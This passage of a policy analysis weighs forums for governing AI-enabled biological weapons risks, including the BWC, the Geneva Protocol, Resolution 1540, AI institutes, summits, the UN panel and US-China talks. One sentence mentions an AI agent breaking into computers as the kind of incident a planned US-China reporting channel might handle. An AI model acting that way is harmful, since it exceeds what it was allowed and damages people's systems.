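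One reason to use another forum is the treaty's design. Giordano argues that governments wrote treaties like the BWC to control state programmes that grew pathogens in secure facilities, but universities, start-ups and contract laboratories now share the relevant capabilities. He does not think this makes the treaties obsolete. Pacific Forum's *The Pilot*, a series of policy briefs, says the BWC has too few resources for its existing work, let alone a larger role. Any one government can also block a BWC decision on AI.

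A new forum could also be held up by the need for every member to agree. Governments have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, under a separate treaty on conventional weapons. Those talks also require every member to agree, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). In November 2026 nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia were opposed, and countries agreed only to spend two more years on proposals. "Diplomats are very slow," said Meyer, who spoke for Brazil at the meeting and also chairs the BWC Working Group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

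The table compares the BWC with the main alternatives.

| Forum | Who belongs | What it can decide | Reach over AI companies | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | 189 states | Shared readings of the treaty, by consensus | Through national laws | Main decisions about every five years |
| Geneva Protocol | Nearly 150 states | Nothing at present, as it has no meetings | None | No schedule |
| Resolution 1540 | The Security Council's 15 members decide for all 193 UN members | Binding duties, unless a permanent member vetoes them | Through national laws | Months, if the Council agrees |
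| AI institutes' network | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Shared testing methods | Direct, if companies cooperate | Months |
| AI summits | Varies; 28 countries and the EU at the first | Voluntary declarations | Direct, through voluntary pledges | About once a year |
| UN panel and dialogue on AI | All UN members, with 40 experts on the panel | Reports and discussion | Companies can take part but acquire no duties | Yearly |
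| US-China talks | Two governments | Whatever both leaders accept | Through each government's power over its own developers | Months, or not at all |

### The Geneva Protocol

The murmurings that Guthrie reports produced no agreed alternative forum. He considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice because its remit would cover investigations of alleged use and the scientific advice to support them. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so its members could create a scientific body without balancing it with a cooperation mechanism. Its members also include Egypt, Israel and Syria, which are not parties to the BWC.

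The Protocol is a much weaker choice for AI. It covers only use in war, whereas AI is most likely to help with design and laboratory work, long before anyone uses a weapon. It does not cover an attack by a private group in peacetime or require governments to regulate companies. It also has no secretariat, regular meetings or voting rules, so governments would have to convene a conference and agree on how it would make decisions, which could revive the argument about consensus.

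Many developing countries might also stay away from a forum without Article X. They have spent years bargaining for a cooperation fund, and would have little reason to help build a forum that other countries favored mainly because it did not need such a fund.

The Protocol is more promising for investigating attacks, because the Secretary-General's Mechanism already looks into alleged violations of it. Governments could strengthen that mechanism without waiting for consensus among the BWC's members, for example by paying for laboratories that can recognise engineered sequences.

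### Resolution 1540

Security Council Resolution 1540 comes closest to covering private users of AI. It requires every UN member to outlaw private weapons-making and to control "related materials". The resolution defines these to include technology that someone could use to design a weapon, so it covers more information than Article I of the BWC does.

However, the definition covers technology only if a multilateral treaty or arrangement covers it, or a government has put it on a national control list. A biological design tool that nobody has listed may therefore fall outside it. In Resolution 2325 of 2016, the Council encouraged states to control access to information that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and told them to take account of rapid scientific advances, but neither resolution mentions AI.

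The UN Security Council could quickly adopt a resolution on AI-enabled biological risks that would bind every UN member without a treaty or ratification. But the United States, China and Russia are permanent members, so the main AI powers could each use a veto to protect their own developers. When the Council adopted Resolution 1540, several developing countries objected that 15 governments were legislating for everyone else. A binding rule on AI models would provoke the same objection, probably more strongly, because most economies want the technology.

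The committee that oversees the resolution reviews national laws and matches countries with offers of help. It has no inspectors and cannot punish a government with weak laws. It could still add AI safeguards to the subjects it asks governments about, and the answers would give the BWC's members information they don't have now.

### AI institutes and summits

Government AI institutes have the technical staff that BWC delegations lack. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024. Companies let some of the institutes test unreleased models. The network's early joint tests dealt with subjects other than biological risks, including cybersecurity and how models behave in different languages.

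The network can improve tests but can't require any company to use them. China was not a founding member, so a common test might not be used on many of the models that anyone can download.

Governments have discussed biology more directly at the AI summits. At the first, in Britain in 2023, 28 countries including China and the United States said they were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using biological weapons. Their statement cited the BWC and Resolution 1540, but China did not join it. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, separately promised to set thresholds for severe risks.

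The Seoul statement is much more specific about AI than anything in the BWC draft of October 2025. Its 27 governments could agree on it partly because it was voluntary and the states hardest to persuade were absent. But each summit's host chooses the emphasis, and the hosts in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026 gave more attention to economic opportunity. Work on biological risks that depended on the summits could lose its place on the agenda after a year.

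### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments, companies and others. The panel's 40 experts summarise research in yearly reports, which are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The dialogue cannot adopt binding rules.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue on AI Governance deal only with non-military AI. The panel could probably study whether chatbots help criminals make a pathogen, but a state weapons programme is outside its remit. The founding resolution does not single out biological risks, so the experts will decide how much attention to give them. The panel also lacks the support of the United States, one of only two countries that voted against appointing its members in February 2026.

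These bodies suit developing countries better than the institutes' network does, because every UN member can join the dialogue. They could give a BWC delegate from a small country a reliable account of what AI can do. Governments would still need another forum to create obligations based on that account.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have most of the leading AI developers, so no other pair of governments could do as much about these risks. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes how their talks began badly at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, where the Chinese side treated American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. That November the two governments still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then showed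 little interest in talks until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) urged the US and Chinese governments to ensure that AI models did not help anyone acquire biological weapons. They cited an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing requests about making such weapons. After the summit in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a "protocol" to keep non-state actors from getting hold of powerful models, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

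Official statements since then have been more general. In September the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither government mentions biology in the wording quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Talks on testing could easily include biological risk, because developers already test for it.

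Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when negotiations would start. The two presidents also issued a declaration with Russia that day. The text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers nuclear risks, UN reform, fuel supplies and international courts but does not mention biological weapons or AI.

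The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, but it may be a poor fit for biology. Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to handle events such as an AI agent breaking into computers or an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. They say each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which are serious enough to share. A useful biological channel would have to cover attempts, because if the governments shared only incidents that caused physical or economic harm, they would leave out a user whom a company caught trying to design a pathogen.

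### Lewis's argument for fewer participants

*Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026), published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, makes the most direct argument against starting at the UN. Lewis considers calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons unrealistic at present because three necessary conditions are missing: the parties must see the same danger, agree that it needs a response, and be few in number.

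Lewis takes his model from the Cold War. Leaders in Washington and Moscow remembered the Second World War, and the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them into a generation of agreements. He sees no comparable shared fear of AI. He thinks the UN's membership is too diffuse for it to begin the discussion, and he would not give companies equal standing with governments, because that could turn negotiations into seminars. An agreement without China would have little value, but he warns that Beijing might negotiate mainly to slow American progress. In conventional arms talks, he writes, China proposed thresholds that covered US weapons but not its own.

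The BWC's history suggests that two powers can agree on a text quickly. Negotiators in Geneva made little progress until the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in August 1971, and the treaty opened for signature eight months later. But neither had a way to tell whether the other was complying, and the Soviet Union went on to run a large secret weapons programme.

The two governments announced their dialogue less than four weeks after he published, which weakens his claim that China seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously. It is too early to call those talks serious, and the lack of any mention of biology is consistent with his view that the two governments lack a shared sense of this threat. He also understates the threat. He writes that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car, which overlooks the anthrax letters of 2001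 and Japan's attacks on Chinese cities during the Second World War.

Lewis's advice on companies is the hardest to apply to AI. Governments can exclude developers from negotiations over obligations, but they depend on those developers for evidence about what the models can do. Lewis says that managing the risk requires asking what existing agreements need as a supplement, and he does not propose abandoning the BWC.

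### The case for staying

The BWC already contains a legal ban that almost every country has accepted, which would take a new forum longest to negotiate. Governments that started again would have to agree on the ban as well as the rules on AI, and both might end up weaker.

Broad membership also matters because someone can download an open model in one country, order DNA from another and work in a third. A US-China agreement could bind the developers of many models, but it would not give other countries laws against making biological weapons or the staff to enforce them. The BWC also gives countries without AI companies a say in safeguards that will affect their scientists.

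Supporters of the treaty also fear that a separate forum would split the norm against biological weapons. If the strongest states made their own rules on AI and biology, others could conclude that the treaty no longer dealt with the serious dangers, and a government accused of a breach could choose whichever forum suited it. This is a good argument against replacing the BWC but a less convincing one against supplementing it, because Resolution 1540 and the Australia Group have existed alongside the treaty for decades and no state has withdrawn.

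Keeping the issue within the BWC could also have a drawback. Fluegel, who wants the United States to work through the treaty, warned in 2025 that the treaty's slow pace might drive the administration to other disarmament forums. Responsible Statecraft suggested combining the two approaches by having the United States, Russia and possibly China use BWC meetings for talks kept separate from the war in Ukraine. Russia blocked the annual meeting in December 2025, which was a poor start for this idea but did not rule out private talks.

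### Dividing the work

Governments can use more than one forum. Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommends strengthening existing agreements, with the BWC as an immediate priority, while also creating new ones. For AI, technical bodies could write and update the standards, and the BWC could require their use.

The law of the sea already works this way. The 1982 UN convention requires states to make their ships follow "generally accepted" international standards, most of which come from the International Maritime Organization. Governments can therefore tighten a rule on ship safety or pollution without renegotiating the convention.

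For example, the AI institutes could agree on a test for whether a model helps an untrained person plan dangerous laboratory work. The 2027 Review Conference could then declare that the "necessary measures" in Article IV include testing the most capable models by recognised international methods. It would not name a test, so the institutes could replace theirs when models improve. Each government would describe its rules in its yearly declaration, and the proposed scientific mechanism would report on whether the tests address the dangers that different regions face. For DNA orders, the starting point could be the International Organization for Standardization's 2024 standard on synthetic genes, which includes screening.

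This would require consensus once, instead of every time the technology changed. It would also fit the delegations' preference for "technology-agnostic" wording. The United States and China could first agree on a text for other governments to improve, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they submitted identical drafts in 1971.

The objection is that a few rich countries would write standards for everyone. China would have good reason to reject tests designed by a network it had not helped to found, and developing countries might see the word "recognised" as a way to impose American rules. Opening the technical work to any state that wanted to send an expert would help, though it would slow the work somewhat. The Review Conference could also limit the duty to countries where companies develop or host the most capable models. Most governments would then have no new testing duties,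 but would gain a right to ask whether others had met theirs.

### What would prove either side right?

Supporters of a smaller forum would have to show that its members can agree on something specific about biology, and that other countries would adopt rules they had not helped to write. General promises of guardrails are not enough to show either. A written US-China commitment to test models for biological risk before release would be strong evidence of the first, especially if it covered open models and both governments enforced it.

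Those who want to stay with the BWC have to show that its members can adopt a measure that changes what at least one government does about AI. Adopting a report next week would not be enough by itself, because the October 2025 draft consists mostly of encouragement. A Review Conference declaration on AI and Article IV, followed by new national rules, would be much better evidence. If the conference failed to agree even on a scientific body, it would be hard to justify delaying technical work on AI until the treaty's members agree, although the ban on biological weapons would remain in force.
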